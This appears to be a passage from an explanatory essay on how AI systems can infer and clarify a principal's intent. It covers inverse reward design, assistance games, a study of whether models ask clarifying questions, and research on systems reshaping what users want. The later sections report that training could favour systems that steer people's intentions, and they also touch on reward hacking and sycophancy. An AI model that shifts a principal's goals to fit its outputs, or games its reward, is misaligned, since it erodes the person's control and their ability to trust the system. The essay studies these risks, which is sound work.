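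Social norms often can't fill the gaps in a principal's intent. Almost everyone would condemn charging a customer twice, so a capable agent could add a condition against it to a payment module. But no custom settles how much potency to sacrifice for safety when designing an antibiotic. Norms also differ between communities, and a principal may want something that their own community disapproves of. In that case, a system that follows the norms may protect other people, but it is no longer doing what the principal intended.

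### The written objective as evidence

If every objective has gaps, it is risky to approve one at the start and then treat it as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) offers the main alternative, treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind.

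Let *r̃* be the reward that the designer wrote and *r* a possible true reward. Let *V*(*r*, *r̃*) be the amount of true reward that a robot following *r̃* would collect in the designer's environment. Then

*P*(*r* | *r̃*) ∝ *P*(*r*) × exp(β*V*(*r*, *r̃*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*r*, *r*′))

The sum covers every reward *r*′ the designer could have written. The *prior*, *P*(*r*), is the probability of *r* before the designer wrote anything, and β is larger for a designer who chooses more reliably.

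Suppose a robot can take either a paved route or a grass route in the designer's environment. The designer can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along each route, and chooses the one for the paved route. Before this choice, two true rewards seemed equally likely, one that makes the paved route worth 2 points more and one that makes the grass route worth 2 points more. With β = 1, the choice raises the probability that the designer really prefers the paved route from 50% to 88%.

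When the designer never considered something, however, the formula leaves the prior probabilities unchanged. In the paper's main example, a designer called Alice tests her reward where there is no lava, so the reward has no term for lava. A robot that maximises this reward later drives into lava and is destroyed. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests. *V* is therefore the same whether lava is harmless or ruinous, so each possibility keeps its prior probability.

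Suppose a new map has a five-step route across lava and a nine-step detour. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing the lava adds 100 if the lava is harmful. The literal robot compares 5 with 9 and crosses. A robot that assigns a 50% chance to the lava being harmful calculates an expected penalty of 5 + 50 = 55 for crossing, so it takes the detour.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments, and that the system can ask the user about the situations it is most uncertain about. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as observations of one intent. This makes the designers' work easier, and a condition missing from one reward may appear in another.

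### Assistance games and the value of a question

An *assistance game* extends the idea from the written reward to everything the person says and does. The person and the robot share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn about the payoff as it works, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot. The robot may gain a lot from human input, but only if it is uncertain about its objective.

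On the lava map, a robot that thinks there is a 50% chance of harm and can't ask takes the detour, for a penalty of 9. If it asks first, the penalty is 5 when the lava is harmless and 9 when it isn't, an average of 7. It should therefore ask if asking adds a penalty of less than 2.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the robot starts with a 0.1% probability that lava is harmful, a question is worth only about 0.1, so even a small penalty for questions will make it cross without asking. If the prior rules out harmful lava altogether, the robot will never ask. If the prior overstates the danger, the robot will avoid harmless new surfaces or keep interrupting people about them. Someone has to choose the prior, and that person may have the same blind spots as whoever wrote the reward.

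Computation is another obstacle. With ten features and five possible weights for each, the designer could have written almost ten million rewards, and an exact calculation requires finding the robot's best behaviour under each one. Larger problems need approximations. An assistance game is even harder to solve, because the robot must also model how the person will respond to it.

Both methods also assume that the person has a true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes it as something the designer "knows implicitly". That fairly describes the *Annals* authors, but not an EvalGen user who, faced with the hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". When questioned, such a person may make up an answer on the spot.

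### Do current models ask?

An AI system doesn't need the full mathematics to notice that a request might be incomplete and ask about it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests whether models do this. In its example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

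The experiment used 500 planning problems in five settings, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each problem, an imaginary person had up to six goals and a mistaken picture of the starting situation. The model saw the plan that the person expected and some of the goals, and had to list all the goals. It could infer some of the hidden goals from the plan. For instance, if the plan included calibrating a camera, the person might want a photograph.

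None of the four models asked a question without being told to, but the prompt required an immediate answer, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, where asking is easier. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered as the person. The table shows averages over the five settings for the two models that completed all of them, using the same wording before and after.

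| | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed exactly the right goals | 18% | 24% | 29% | 24% |
| Added goals the person didn't have | 17% | 33% | 11% | 36% |

Asking questions sometimes helped a great deal. With a different wording, Gemma's success at stacking blocks rose from 11% to 47%. But both models added unwanted goals much more often after receiving answers. A principal who sees a system ask sensible questions may trust its objective more, even though the answers have led it to include goals the principal never wanted.

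The simulated person was partly at fault because it occasionally gave false information, such as claiming that the incomplete list of goals was complete. But real people give unhelpful answers too, and a system has to cope with them. All the models were also fairly small, with downloadable weights, so the leading models may do much better.

A system also has to choose when to ask for clarification. TiCoder asks questions where its candidate programs disagree, which suits a single request. For longer projects, *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends asking when new feedback contradicts something the person said earlier. If someone who has always wanted short captions asks for a long one, the system should ask about the change instead of silently treating it as a new rule or ignoring it.

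### When the system helps to form the intent

Suppose a manager wants a two-page report, and an AI system shows her drafts of six, seven and eight pages. She settles on "no more than seven". The system writes that limit into its objective, which now matches her intent. A reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong, even though the system's drafts had changed what she wanted.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is a general problem with using intent to test whether a system is safe. If a system's success depends on how well outcomes match what people want, it can succeed by changing either the outcomes or what people want. Changing what people want may be easier, so training could favour systems that influence people's intentions, even if nobody designed them to and they have no plan to gain power. Mitelut and colleagues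 want developers to measure and limit a system's effect on people's future control over their lives, separately from how well it satisfies their present wishes.

They support this with simulations in which an AI system recommends actions to simulated people. The system could change their values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how these values change, the simulations show that the effect is possible but not how strong it is in real users.

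The argument also depends on when someone measures the intent. If the system's reward depends on the manager's recorded two-page limit, the system gains nothing by changing her mind. But it also gets no credit if she sees the drafts and decides, for good reasons, that two pages is too short.

Some changes in the grading studies look like the manager's. Participants relaxed "all" to "most" after seeing what the model produced, and experts adopted formatting they had just been shown. They may have learned what a model could do, or noticed something useful. Neither study found that a system had steered anyone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) concludes that current models don't flatter users enough to polarise their choices, and its participants disliked a more flattering version. But a system can also influence people through the options it shows them, as the drafts did.

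*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) suggests studying such cases by comparing the goal a person first states with the one they endorse after a long interaction. If the person comes to prefer options they first judged worse, the interaction may have helped to form the goal. This comparison would detect a change but not its cause. A stronger test would give the same request to two systems and show each system's results to a different group of people. If each group came to prefer the features of the results it saw, the outputs would be shaping intent and not merely revealing it.

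Principals can also keep a record of what they wanted earlier and compare it with what they want now. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* advises experts to write their criteria before they see any outputs. They can still revise the criteria later, but they will know that they have changed them. *Agentic Artifact Creation* proposes that the system keep a record of what the person wants, with lasting preferences marked separately from provisional choices and from the system's own guesses. The person has to be able to inspect and correct that record, because an unchallenged guess could otherwise be mistaken later for something they had asked for.
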